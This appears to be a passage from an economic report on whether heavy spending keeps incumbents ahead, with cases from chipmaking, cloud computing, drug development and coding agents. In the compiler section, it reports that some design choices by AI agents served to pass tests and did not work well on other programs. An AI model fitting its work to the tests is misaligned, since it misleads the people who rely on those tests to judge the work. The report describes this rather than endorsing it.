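Intel had the world's most advanced factories for decades. In 2011 it introduced a new kind of transistor that stood on its side, several years before its competitors. It lost this lead when its next major generation, planned for about 2016, was not produced in large numbers until 2019, a year after TSMC had begun making comparable chips. In 2020 Intel announced that the following generation would be late too, and it later hired TSMC to make parts of its processors. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

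TSMC overtook Intel in 2018, even though Intel spent about $15 billion on plant and equipment that year and TSMC spent about $10 billion. Intel also had the lead and the revenue, so the fact that it fell behind is hard to reconcile with the argument that spending keeps an incumbent ahead.

Some of the failure was technical. Intel tried to shrink its circuits aggressively with older printing machines. Intel, Samsung and TSMC had all helped finance ASML's research on extreme ultraviolet light, but Samsung and TSMC used the new machines in production first.

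Renting out its factories also helped TSMC overtake Intel by giving it more volume. TSMC had orders from phone-chip designers, graphics companies and many others, which helped pay for the next factory and gave its engineers more wafers on which to find and correct defects. Intel mostly made its own processors for personal computers and servers, and it had largely missed the phone market. The Next Platform reports that Intel's fixed costs had for the first time exceeded its variable costs, so an idle production line hurt it more than before.

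Over these years the number of leading-edge manufacturers fell and the leader changed. This should not encourage start-ups much, because TSMC needed 31 years and its customers' money to pass Intel. TSMC may be harder to overtake than Intel was. In the second quarter of 2026, it accounted for nearly four-fifths of the combined revenue growth of the ten largest contract manufacturers.

### Start-ups after Amazon began renting out servers

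Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006, so an internet start-up no longer had to buy servers before it knew how many customers it would have.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, measured how this changed start-up funding. They collected data on the first funding rounds of 8,961 American start-ups between 2002 and 2010. In eight sectors, including software, retail and media, companies tended to deliver their product online and could use Amazon's service. Companies in other sectors, such as drug makers and semiconductor firms, gained little from it. Ewens and colleagues compared how funding changed in the two groups after 2005, so that a general boom or slump in venture capital would not distort the result.

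First funding rounds shrank by 15 to 27 percent, or $670,000 to $1.3 million, in the online sectors relative to the comparison sectors. The number of companies receiving first funding each year rose from about 375 to more than 700 in the online sectors and from about 350 to 450 in the comparison sectors.

A small model explains why cheaper servers brought in so many more companies. An investor pays X to test an idea. If the test succeeds, the investor pays a further Y for a chance p of owning a business worth V. The investment makes sense if the chance that the test succeeds is at least

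X / (pV − Y)

Suppose V is $100 million, p is 40 percent and Y is $10 million, so pV − Y is $30 million. If the test costs $4 million, an idea needs at least a 13.3 percent chance of passing to be worth testing. If the test costs $2 million, the minimum falls to 6.7 percent, and many ideas that were too unlikely to succeed become worth trying.

The start-ups did look riskier. Their founders were younger and less likely to have started a company before, and more of the companies failed. But those that received a second round of funding had gained 15 to 20 percent more in value since the first round than similar companies in the comparison sectors. Investors spread their money over more companies and joined fewer boards.

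Other changes in those years could have had similar effects. The results changed little when Ewens and colleagues left out companies connected with mobile apps, or when they separately left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis. The effects disappeared when they pretended that Amazon had launched its service a year earlier or later. Free open-source software may also have reduced costs, but it was already in wide use before 2006.

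Renting servers from Amazon made it cheaper for newcomers to find out whether customers wanted a product, but not to build a large business. Three years after their first funding, companies in the online sectors had raised as much money in total as those elsewhere. Renting also costs more per unit than owning. Dropbox, which stores files for its users, rented storage from Amazon until 2015, then moved to its own servers to save money. Catch-up cost may therefore have changed much less than the number of entrants.

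The American study does not show whether established firms lost customers, but the 2013 fall in Chinese cloud prices gives some evidence. Lu and colleagues estimate that an industry one standard deviation more dependent on cloud services gained 13 to 25 percent more new firms after prices fell, and that its sales-based concentration index fell by 19 to 28 percent. Closures also rose, especially among small firms, so many of the newcomers probably did not last.

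### Software that competitors could not rent

During the same years, large companies were spending heavily on software that no one else could use. Bessen (2023), in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, estimates that American firms spend about $240 billion a year on software for their own use, with most of the spending by large firms. Walmart's systems track more than 100,000 products per store and adjust stocks as demand changes. Large banks use customers' transaction records to decide whom to offer credit. Such systems let a company improve quality by offering more variety or a closer fit to each customer.

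Bessen links this spending to the persistence of leading firms, measured by the chance that one of an industry's four largest firms will drop out of the top four within four years. For banks, that chance fell from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s, and across all industries it is about half what it was in 2000. In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) looked for something else that had changed at the same time. They found that the gap between leading and second-tier firms in spending on their own software had widened by a large amount, while the gaps in mergers, research spending and lobbying had not widened in step. The top four firms in each industry have increased their spending on their own software eightfold since 2000, according to *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of an essay by Bessen.

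Successful firms can also afford more software, so their spending could be a result of their lead. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen, 2020) addresses this with instrumental variables, a method that isolates differences in spending that the firms' own success should not have caused. It estimates that firms' own information technology accounts for most of the rise in concentration since 1980. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023) also concludes that investment in information technology was one of the main causes of the rise.

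The rise in concentration may have been small. ITIF's *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (2021), from a think tank that disputes claims of growing monopoly, found that the average share of the four largest firms rose by only 1 percentage point between 2002 and 2017. If that is right, there was little increase in those years for software to have caused. But the finding on persistence could still hold, because the top four can keep the same combined share while becoming much harder to displace.

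Bessen and colleagues also found that high markups were associated with more turnover among industry leaders. The rising markups in industries that hire AI specialists are therefore weak evidence that the leaders there are secure.

Of the evidence from before coding agents, Bessen's work most directly supports the argument that spending on engineering protects established firms, but it does not show how much of the protection came from the code. Bessen argues that competitors could not copy these systems, even when they could rent some of the components, because the systems combined software with data, equipment and new ways of organising work. A coding agent might help a small retailer write a stock-control program as good as Walmart's, but it would not supply Walmart's sales records or warehouses. Cheaper code will weaken the leaders if code was the main obstacle for competitors, but it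 may help the leaders if the main obstacle was data, because they have more data to use it on.

*Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2026) models this second possibility. In the model, firms use AI to process raw data and learn from it. When a firm has more data than it can process, additional data makes it worse off. Cheaper compute removes this overload, so it helps the firms with the most data. Firms with little data or compute gain instead from data that someone else has already processed. Access to such data makes markets less concentrated and leaders' positions less secure.

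Mihet and colleagues tested the model on data from 2000 to 2023, using two events: the launch of Amazon's cloud service in 2006 and the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The results supported both predictions. A language model can be thought of as processed data for rent, because its developer has already extracted what is useful from a huge amount of text. A small firm that uses one gets some of the benefit of that text without having to collect it.

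Amazon's rented servers thus help newcomers in one study and data-rich firms in another. Both can be right, because twice as many start-ups may enter a market while its data-rich leader gets further ahead of each of them. Some start-ups could still overtake the leader. *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*, by Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, presents a model in which small firms that are good at using data can overtake traditional incumbents if someone finances their early losses.

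A company can also charge others to use its system, a middle course between keeping it private and losing it to imitators. Amazon developed much of its cloud service for its own online shop before selling access to outsiders. Bessen would like more companies to do the same. They may hesitate because they would be giving up a known advantage for uncertain revenue.

### When renting puts newcomers on equal terms

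Renting helps newcomers most when the owner charges large and small customers the same price, has enough capacity for all of them, and does not sell a competing product. In 2025 and 2026, each of these conditions held in some places but not others.

Cloud providers publish their prices, but some customers pay less than others. Amazon advertises discounts of up to 72 percent for customers that commit to a level of use for one or three years. An established company can predict its use that far ahead, while a start-up may not know whether it will survive that long. The start-up's disadvantage depends on how much of its budget goes on compute. If compute is 10 percent of its costs and it pays 30 percent more than an established competitor, its total costs are about 3 percent higher. If agents do most of the engineering and compute reaches 60 percent of costs, the same price difference raises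 total costs by 18 percent. Price differences that hardly mattered to a software company in 2015 could therefore matter a good deal to one that relies on coding agents.

Chip factories were short of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's report on that quarter, in 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026), describes TSMC's advanced production lines as full, mainly with chips for AI servers. Samsung raised its prices for advanced chips. The shortage had begun to reach older production lines, because AI servers also need simpler components such as power controllers. Companies that design chips for consumer electronics kept placing orders, partly because they feared others would crowd them out.

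Many of those consumer-chip companies are well established, but their products earn less per wafer than AI chips do. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* describes leading-edge manufacturing as a premium tier that favours companies whose finished systems are valuable enough to justify the price. On this view, scarce capacity goes to whoever can earn the most from it. A newcomer with a very profitable product might outbid an established firm with thin margins, but most newcomers have no profitable product yet.

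A supplier may also have its own reasons to favour a newcomer. CoreWeave, which began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, now competes with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in renting out AI chips. Nvidia invested in it, and in February 2025 CoreWeave became the first cloud company to make one of Nvidia's newest systems generally available. Its three larger rivals design their own AI chips, so Nvidia has an interest in customers that do not, though few start-ups are useful to a supplier in this way.

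Owners differ most in whether they compete with their customers. TSMC sells no chips of its own design, so a customer can show it a new product without giving the plans to a competitor. Samsung and Intel sell their own chips, which makes some designers wary of using their factories. Cloud providers commonly compete with their customers. Netflix has rented servers from Amazon for years while competing with Amazon's video service, apparently without harm. AI developers that sell models to software companies and also sell their own software are a newer case.

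The conflict becomes more serious when capacity runs short, because the owner then has to choose between renting it to customers and using it itself. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company's cloud business would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the AI chips installed in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept some of them for its own AI products and research.

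## Drug development: rising research costs and small firms

A drug company can spend ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars before it knows whether it has a product. The spending is sunk, because most drugs that enter human trials fail, and a failed drug is worth almost nothing to anyone else. The cost of each approved drug has also risen for decades. Yet most new drugs now begin in small firms, even though drug development is where we would most expect heavy research spending to protect established firms.

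### What an approved drug costs

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell contrasts this with the falling price of research tools such as DNA sequencing. ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes how fast computer chips improve.) The decline stopped around 2010, and a modest recovery followed, partly because companies turned to rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

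Scannell links the decline to the success of older drugs. When a patent expires, generic copies often sell for about a tenth of the original price, and generics now fill more than 90 percent of American prescriptions. A new drug has to improve on a cheap one that already works, so companies moved to diseases they understood less well, such as advanced Alzheimer's. For those diseases, tests in cells and animals are poor at predicting what will help patients. Scannell argues that a better test is generally worth more than testing a hundred times as many molecules. Cheaper research tools therefore did little to make drugs cheaper to develop, and cheaper compute could have the same limited effect.

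Patent expiry also limits how long a lead can last. The cost of catching up falls sharply on a date everyone knows in advance, so an established company has to keep finding or buying new drugs.

Estimates of the cost per drug differ partly in how they treat failures and waiting time. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development produced one of the best-known figures, $2.6 billion. Scientific American's *Cost to Develop New Pharmaceutical Drug Now Exceeds $2.5B* breaks it down into $1.4 billion of spending and $1.2 billion in returns investors gave up while waiting.

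Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, used public accounts and trial records instead of confidential company data. They estimated how much a company's research spending rises with each patient-month (one patient in a trial for one month), then multiplied that amount by the patient-months for each of 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019.

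| Cost per approved drug | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The drug's own research | $150 million | $369 million |
| With the cost of capital | $193 million | $525 million |
| With failed drugs as well | $708 million | $1.31 billion |

Failures add far more to the cost of developing a drug than the cost of capital does, so a technology that prevented failures would save much more money than one that only saved time. The mean development cost is nearly twice the median because a few drugs were extremely expensive. Excluding two of the 38 drugs lowers the mean by about a quarter.

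The largest drug companies spend more per drug than they did in 2010. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* puts the 2025 average for 20 of them at $2.67 billion. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the 2010 average at $1.19 billion, although Deloitte followed fewer companies then. Deloitte projects that the 20 companies will earn 7.0 percent a year on their late-stage drugs, but only 2.9 percent without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. For most of these companies, heavy spending has not brought high returns. This resembles John Sutton's model, in which firms outspend each other and only break even.

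### Where new drugs begin

Small firms' share of new drugs grew while the cost per drug was rising. IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S* (2025) tracks companies that spend less than $200 million a year on research and have less than $500 million in revenue. These firms originated 43.5 percent of the new drugs launched worldwide in 2005–09 and 65 percent of those launched in 2020–24, or 58 percent excluding drugs launched only in China.

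Small firms take fewer drugs to market themselves than they originate. They filed the FDA application for 126 of the 273 new drugs launched in the United States in 2020–24, or 46 percent. Because the 65 percent is a worldwide figure, the gap between the two shares does not show how many drugs changed hands. IQVIA's *Emerging and established biopharma renegotiate the value of clinical innovation* (2019) makes a more direct comparison. In 2013–18, small firms launched 55 percent of the drugs they had originated, up from 41 percent in the previous five years.

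More recent counts also show smaller companies winning most approvals, although the definition of "smaller" varies between counts. Evaluate's *Biotech Sponsors Dominate 2024 FDA Approvals* attributes almost two-thirds of 2024 approvals to biotech companies, up from less than half in 2023. In the first part of 2025, the 20 largest companies won nine of 28 approvals for small-molecule drugs (mostly pills), according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation* (2025).

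Few of the small firms that launch a drug grow into large companies. Over the past decade, 176 small firms launched new drugs in the United States. The IQVIA Institute found that 69 kept their drug and stayed in business, larger companies bought 58, and 21 licensed their drug to a larger company. The rest changed in other ways, and some failed.

Large companies have come to depend on these purchases. Deloitte found that 61 percent of the late-stage drugs at its 20 companies came from outside, but they made up only 43 percent of the projected value. The average outside drug was therefore worth about half as much as the average in-house one. So small firms do much of the discovery, but in every disease area, three companies still account for more than half of the value of the 20 companies' late-stage drugs.

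### Why small firms discover drugs and large firms sell them

The standard explanation for this division of labour comes from *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986), which examines why inventors often lose out to the companies that follow them. A revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, gives the example of the British company EMI, which invented the CAT scanner. EMI introduced the scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead to later entrants within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

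In Teece's account, the profit from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and on who controls the complementary assets. Some of these assets are generic, such as a factory that can make almost anyone's running shoes, so an inventor can hire them. Others are specialised, such as the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. Contracts for specialised assets are risky because someone has to invest money that they will lose if the partnership breaks down.

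If an invention is easy to copy, success depends on access to the specialised assets, and the inventor may earn little. But strong patents give the inventor time to build the missing assets or license the invention, so a firm that only does research can survive. Teece considered such protection the exception, but noted that patents protect new chemical products fairly well.

Most drugs are new chemicals, so a small firm can patent a molecule, show its results to several large companies and sell to the highest bidder with little fear that one of them will copy it. The buyer supplies what the small firm lacks: money and staff for large trials, experience with regulators, and a sales force that doctors already know. Software start-ups cannot rely on patents to the same extent.

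Size helps drug companies most in clinical trials. Mulcahy and colleagues found that the 20 companies with the largest research budgets carried out 80.8 percent of all trial activity in 2019. An extra patient-month cost them about $6,200, compared with $8,500 at smaller companies, although the two groups may run different kinds of trials. IQVIA found in 2019 that small firms' drugs reached the market faster if a large company took them over, and that drugs launched by small firms sold less on average. Large companies probably choose the most promising drugs, so these differences may not be due entirely to their sales forces.

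Small firms can also hire contract research organisations to run their trials, much as chip companies without factories hire TSMC to make their chips. IQVIA is one of the largest of these organisations, so it benefits when small firms develop drugs on their own. Small firms still have to raise the money, however. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025* reports that new share listings raised only $3 billion that year, the least in a decade, although total funding was higher than in any year before the pandemic. When investors hold back, selling to a large company becomes more attractive.

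### Buying a competitor's drug to stop it

A large company may also buy a drug to stop its development. In the 2000s, the American company Questcor had a monopoly with Acthar, a hormone treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013, it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

A hypothetical example shows why an established company can profit from buying a start-up and abandoning its drug. Suppose the established company's own drug is worth $1 billion without competition, and the start-up needs $200 million to finish a similar drug that is certain to work. If the companies sell competing drugs, each drug is worth $400 million. If the established company owns both, they are worth $1.1 billion together. The start-up would finish its drug, for a gain of $200 million. The established company would not, because it would spend $200 million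 to gain $100 million. But it would pay up to $600 million to buy the start-up and avoid the competition, and the start-up would accept anything above $200 million.

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for this pattern in the histories of more than 16,000 drug projects over 25 years. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same type of disease by the same biological mechanism. They then compared the outcomes of those projects with the outcomes of projects whose buyers had no such overlap.

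Acquired drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were 23.4 percent less likely to continue than other acquired projects, although the two groups had progressed similarly before the sale. The difference appeared mainly where the buyer's drug had few competitors and many years left on its patent, which is when a new competitor would reduce the buyer's profits most. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the competition authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of drug acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to end a competing project.

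The study also tests more innocent explanations. The result holds for companies that had only one drug, so it doesn't depend on buyers dropping the weakest of several projects. Only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, which makes it less likely that buyers were after the staff. The study also found no sign that the projects had been in trouble before the sale.

*“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a commentary from the consulting firm Economists Incorporated, highlights the assumptions behind the estimate, including the definition of overlap. Two drugs with the same mechanism can suit different patients, and drugs can compete for the same patients without sharing a mechanism. Another possible objection is that a company with a similar drug knows the science better and recognises a hopeless project sooner, but this would not easily explain why projects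 stop mainly when the buyer has few competitors and a long-lasting patent.

Even if the estimate is right, more than nine in ten acquisitions had some other purpose. The prospect of a sale also encourages investors to fund start-ups, so Cunningham and colleagues consider the overall effect on welfare ambiguous. Such purchases more clearly help leaders keep their position, because an established company with enough cash can remove a challenger without improving its own drug. The wish to remove a challenger may also explain some acquisitions of AI start-ups in the OECD's data.

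### AI drug companies and their results

Both large companies and newcomers have bought computing power. Eli Lilly announced a supercomputer with more than 1,000 Nvidia chips in October 2025. A year earlier, Recursion, an AI drug company founded in 2013, had built one with about 500. But Recursion dropped its most advanced drug in May 2025, after longer-term data did not confirm early signs of benefit. A skin drug from BenevolentAI, another early AI company, had failed in a 2023 trial. Both drugs failed in patients, and more computing power in the laboratory might not have prevented this.

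Partnerships between AI companies and large drug makers follow the older division of labour. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, agreed to design molecules for Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two drug makers paid $82.5 million upfront and promised nearly $3 billion more if the work reached certain goals. A large drug maker with several such partners risks little on any one of them.

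There are signs that AI is helping small firms. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of small firms' AI-assisted drugs passed Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable drugs without AI. Phase I mainly tests safety. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, the AI-assisted drugs did no better than the others, and too few have finished Phase III to judge. The sample is small, and most of these firms used AI to design a molecule for a known biological target, so the results are weaker evidence of AI's ability to find new ways of treating a disease.

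Drug development across the industry has not become faster or cheaper. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials took longer in 2025 and the average gap between trials grew by three months. In Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns*, Deloitte partner Colin Terry says AI has not yet reduced research costs and is "probably one of the contributors" to the rising cost per drug.

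Rentosertib, from the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, has gone further in development than most AI-designed drugs. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used one AI system to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* describes it as the first drug with an AI-discovered target and an AI-generated design to show promise in a Phase IIa trial. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The trial had only 71 patients, divided among three dosing schedules and a placebo.

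Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase III trial in July. The first patient received a first dose on September 9, according to the company's announcement *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026). In this otherwise ordinary trial, about 320 patients take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), Insilico's head, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company has found drug candidates in as little as nine to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico has at least reached this stage as an independent company. It listed its shares in Hong Kong and planned to save time in China by skipping the usual Phase IIb trial.

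### Which stage AI makes cheaper

So far, AI has mostly lowered the cost of discovery, the stage where small firms were already strong. Most of the AI research deals that drug companies signed in 2025 were for discovery, according to Roland. But ASPE, the US health department's policy office, cites estimates that trials take about 95 months, compared with 31 months for the work before them, and account for 69 percent of research costs. Even if AI made all the earlier work free and instant, developing a drug would still take about three-quarters as long and cost more than two-thirds as much as it does now.

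AI could save more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, but it matters where the failures occur. Suppose a Phase I trial costs $10 million and half of all drugs pass, while a Phase II trial costs $30 million and 30 percent pass. The average cost of getting one drug through both is

10 / (0.5 × 0.3) + 30 / 0.3 = $167 million

If 75 percent of drugs pass Phase I, the improvement that Roland reports, the cost falls by 13 percent to $144 million. The same proportional improvement in Phase II instead, to a 45 percent pass rate, saves more, cutting the cost by 33 percent to $111 million.

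Cheaper drug discovery brings in more small firms, but it may weaken each one's bargaining position. If many firms can produce a good molecule in a year, large companies have more sellers to choose from and can pay each of them less. Trial capacity and sales forces remain scarce, so more of the profit goes to the companies that own them. An AI system that could predict which drugs work in patients would make trials less of an obstacle and help small firms reach the market on their own. But large companies might have an advantage in building such a system because they hold unpublished records of thousands of past trials, including the failures.

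## How much software a compute budget buys

Software should be one of the easier products to improve by spending more, because a coding agent can run new code within seconds, read the error messages and try again, while a drug company may wait years to learn whether a molecule works. Experiments from 2026 show that a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens can produce a large working program, but that spending twice as much on the same task with the same model may add very little.

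### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can carry out. It is hard to write because one mistake in it can silently damage every program it translates. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the C language, about 100,000 lines long, in two weeks in early 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, where Carlini works, and had no internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a total cost of just under $20,000.

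No agent directed the others. Each one copied the shared code and claimed a task by saving a small text file that the others could see. It then did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and deleted the file. Each new session started with no memory of the last, so the agents kept notes for later sessions. Carlini specified some of the design, left the details to the agents and worked mostly on the tests.

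Each agent chose its next task by picking a test that the compiler failed, then changed the code until the test passed and picked another. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check that rejected such changes. Agents also tended to spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so Carlini gave them a fast option that ran only a small sample.

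This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to share out. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work, so having 16 of them didn't help. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established free compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, and each agent could look for different bugs in different files.

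The finished compiler could build Linux for three families of processor, as well as several databases and the game Doom. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on an ordinary PC, because its own code for that step was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the changes often broke something else, and Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Spending more on the same agents would probably have improved the compiler little.

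Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the other leading open-source compiler system, read the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team (Lattner 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). Some design choices served to pass the tests and would not work well on other programs, which the project's reported bugs seemed to confirm. Lattner was impressed that the agents had kept such a large system coherent, but saw nothing new in it.

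GCC dates from 1987 and LLVM from 2000, and thousands of people have contributed to them. Twenty thousand dollars would employ a senior American engineer for about a month. But this comparison overstates the agents' achievement, because they built on that earlier work. Lattner says Claude had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM and in effect translated large parts of it into another programming language. People had also written the test suites, and GCC served as the reference for the kernel. The experiment therefore shows how cheaply agents can redo work that others have published. It is much weaker evidence of what it would cost to build a compiler better than GCC, which a firm would need to win customers on quality.

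### What a larger budget adds

Epoch AI, a research institute, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have measured how large a program agents can write on their own. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent receives a program's manual, some sample tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but whose code it cannot see. It must write a new program that produces exactly the same output, including on tests it has never seen.

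Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a set of biology tools, originally about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best attempts failed only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz puts the full cost of a senior engineer at $224,000 a year. At that rate, the same job would cost between $8,600 and $73,000.

When the benchmark came out, no model had rebuilt any of the largest programs, even though one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The best model then solved 56 percent of the tasks, while the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30 percent. Some models may have seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI's checks suggest that memory does not explain most of the results, but they cannot rule out that it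 helped.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, varying the compute budget directly. In one of their benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, agents try to solve real software engineering problems, and automatic tests check their answers. The table shows how three changes affected the share of 100 such problems that the agents solved.

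| Change | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|
| Raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens | +0.3 percentage points |
| Letting the agent submit further answers after its first | +14.4 points |
| Splitting 30 million tokens among ten separate attempts | +2.8 points |

Letting agents submit more answers helped far more than letting them run longer, but nine-tenths of the benefit came within the first three or four submissions. After that, agents mostly repeated themselves. Agents gained 16.0 points when told whether each answer was right and 12.7 when not told. The figure for separate attempts counts a problem as solved if any of the ten succeeds, so a firm would still have to recognise the right one. Splitting the budget across attempts helped only above about 23 million tokens, because smaller budgets left each attempt too few tokens.

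The effect of a larger budget varies greatly by type of work. Using ten times as many tokens raised the models' score by 11.7 points on a set of very hard mathematics problems. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple set-up and treat their results as a lower limit on what extra compute can achieve.

These results also suggest a value for β, John Sutton's measure of how steeply the cost of quality climbs. Nearly doubling the tokens to reach the largest budget raised the agents' score on SWE-Bench Pro by only 0.4 percent in relative terms, to about 67 percent of the problems solved. If a whole product responded to spending in the same way, β would be roughly 150 and the market would have room for more than 70 firms. But the benchmark is a fixed list of problems, whereas a company can build another feature when more tokens stop improving the first. β for a whole product should therefore be much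 lower, though how much lower depends on whether customers want the next feature.

Other researchers think most benchmarks stop too early to show what more spending can achieve. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, written by joelbkr for a group at METR, reports that results on a set of machine-learning engineering tasks kept improving as the number of attempts grew, though the group had expected them to level off. Each single attempt did level off, but agents could see their score as they worked, so they could try many times and keep the best result. The group also expects heavy token use to benefit large software projects that divide into separate parts, but says the limits are still unknown.

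These findings are compatible with the British ones. Once an agent has found the correct fix for a bug, further spending on it adds nothing, whereas an agent can keep making a program faster and measure its speed after every change. Heavy spending is therefore more likely to give rich firms an advantage over poor ones where agents can measure quality and keep improving it, as with the running cost of a large database.

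### Quality that no test captures

Models have improved quickly on work with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results as of November. METR rates tasks by how long human testers took to finish them. In its original results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

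METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check the answer but hard when nobody can say precisely what makes an answer good. Performance on such tasks is also hard to measure because a person has to judge each result, which is slow and expensive, and people tend to disagree.

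Several companies have tried to measure whether agents' code is good enough to use. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), experienced open-source maintainers wrote down what they would require before accepting a change to their code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent in October. Models had trouble working out what the user wanted, following unwritten rules and foreseeing the later consequences of a change. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it benefits if models need a good product around them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on companies' private code, where they had to get things like billing and taxes right. The best agent resolved 38.8 percent, but the benchmark has only ten tasks.

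Epoch AI gave six models some of its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Unwritten rules may handicap incumbents in particular. A company with twenty years of code has many more of them than an entrant starting from nothing, and an agent that breaks one can cause errors in a customer's invoices. Lattner expects agents to make well-documented systems much easier to extend and badly structured ones more confusing than before, so two companies with the same token budget could end up with software of quite different quality.

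### The people who direct the agents

Lattner thinks that as writing code gets cheaper, the scarce resource becomes deciding which systems should exist, a point close to Langlois's objection to Schumpeter. A firm can use more tokens to produce ten versions of a product, but someone still has to find out whether anyone needs it, and cheaper code doesn't make customers respond any faster.

Someone also has to check the agents' code. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. A firm can pay for agents to review other agents' code, as Carlini did, but a reviewer that misinterprets what the customer wanted may approve code with the same error.

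Coordination has become easier in that adding agents to a project is faster than hiring developers. Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), an essay by the software consultant Patrick McKenzie, describes a hedge fund's system that runs from two to more than a hundred agents at once. McKenzie used to manage two or three agents at a time, but now sends a short message to a managing agent, and ten more start work within seconds. Finding one good developer took weeks. The fund pays McKenzie as a consultant and owns a large stake in Anthropic, which supplies the agents.

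Brooks's law still partly applies to agents. The 16 agents that interfered with each other's work on the Linux kernel could not divide the task until Carlini found a way to split it. New agents also have to learn the project, as new employees do. Every session in Carlini's experiment began with agents learning the project, which is one reason they read about 14 tokens for each one they wrote.

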